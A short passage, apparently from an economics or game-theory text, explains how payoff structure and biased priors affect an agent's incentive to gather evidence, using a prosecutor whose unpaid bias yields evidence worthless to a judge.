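These results depend on a payoff of 1 for the right decision and 0 for a wrong one. With other payoffs, an agent with a biased preference can do strictly better than one with a different prior. The agent must also care about being right, since otherwise he would learn nothing without pay, whatever his prior. The prosecutor doesn't care about being right, and if nobody pays him, his bias leads him to produce evidence that is worth nothing to the judge.
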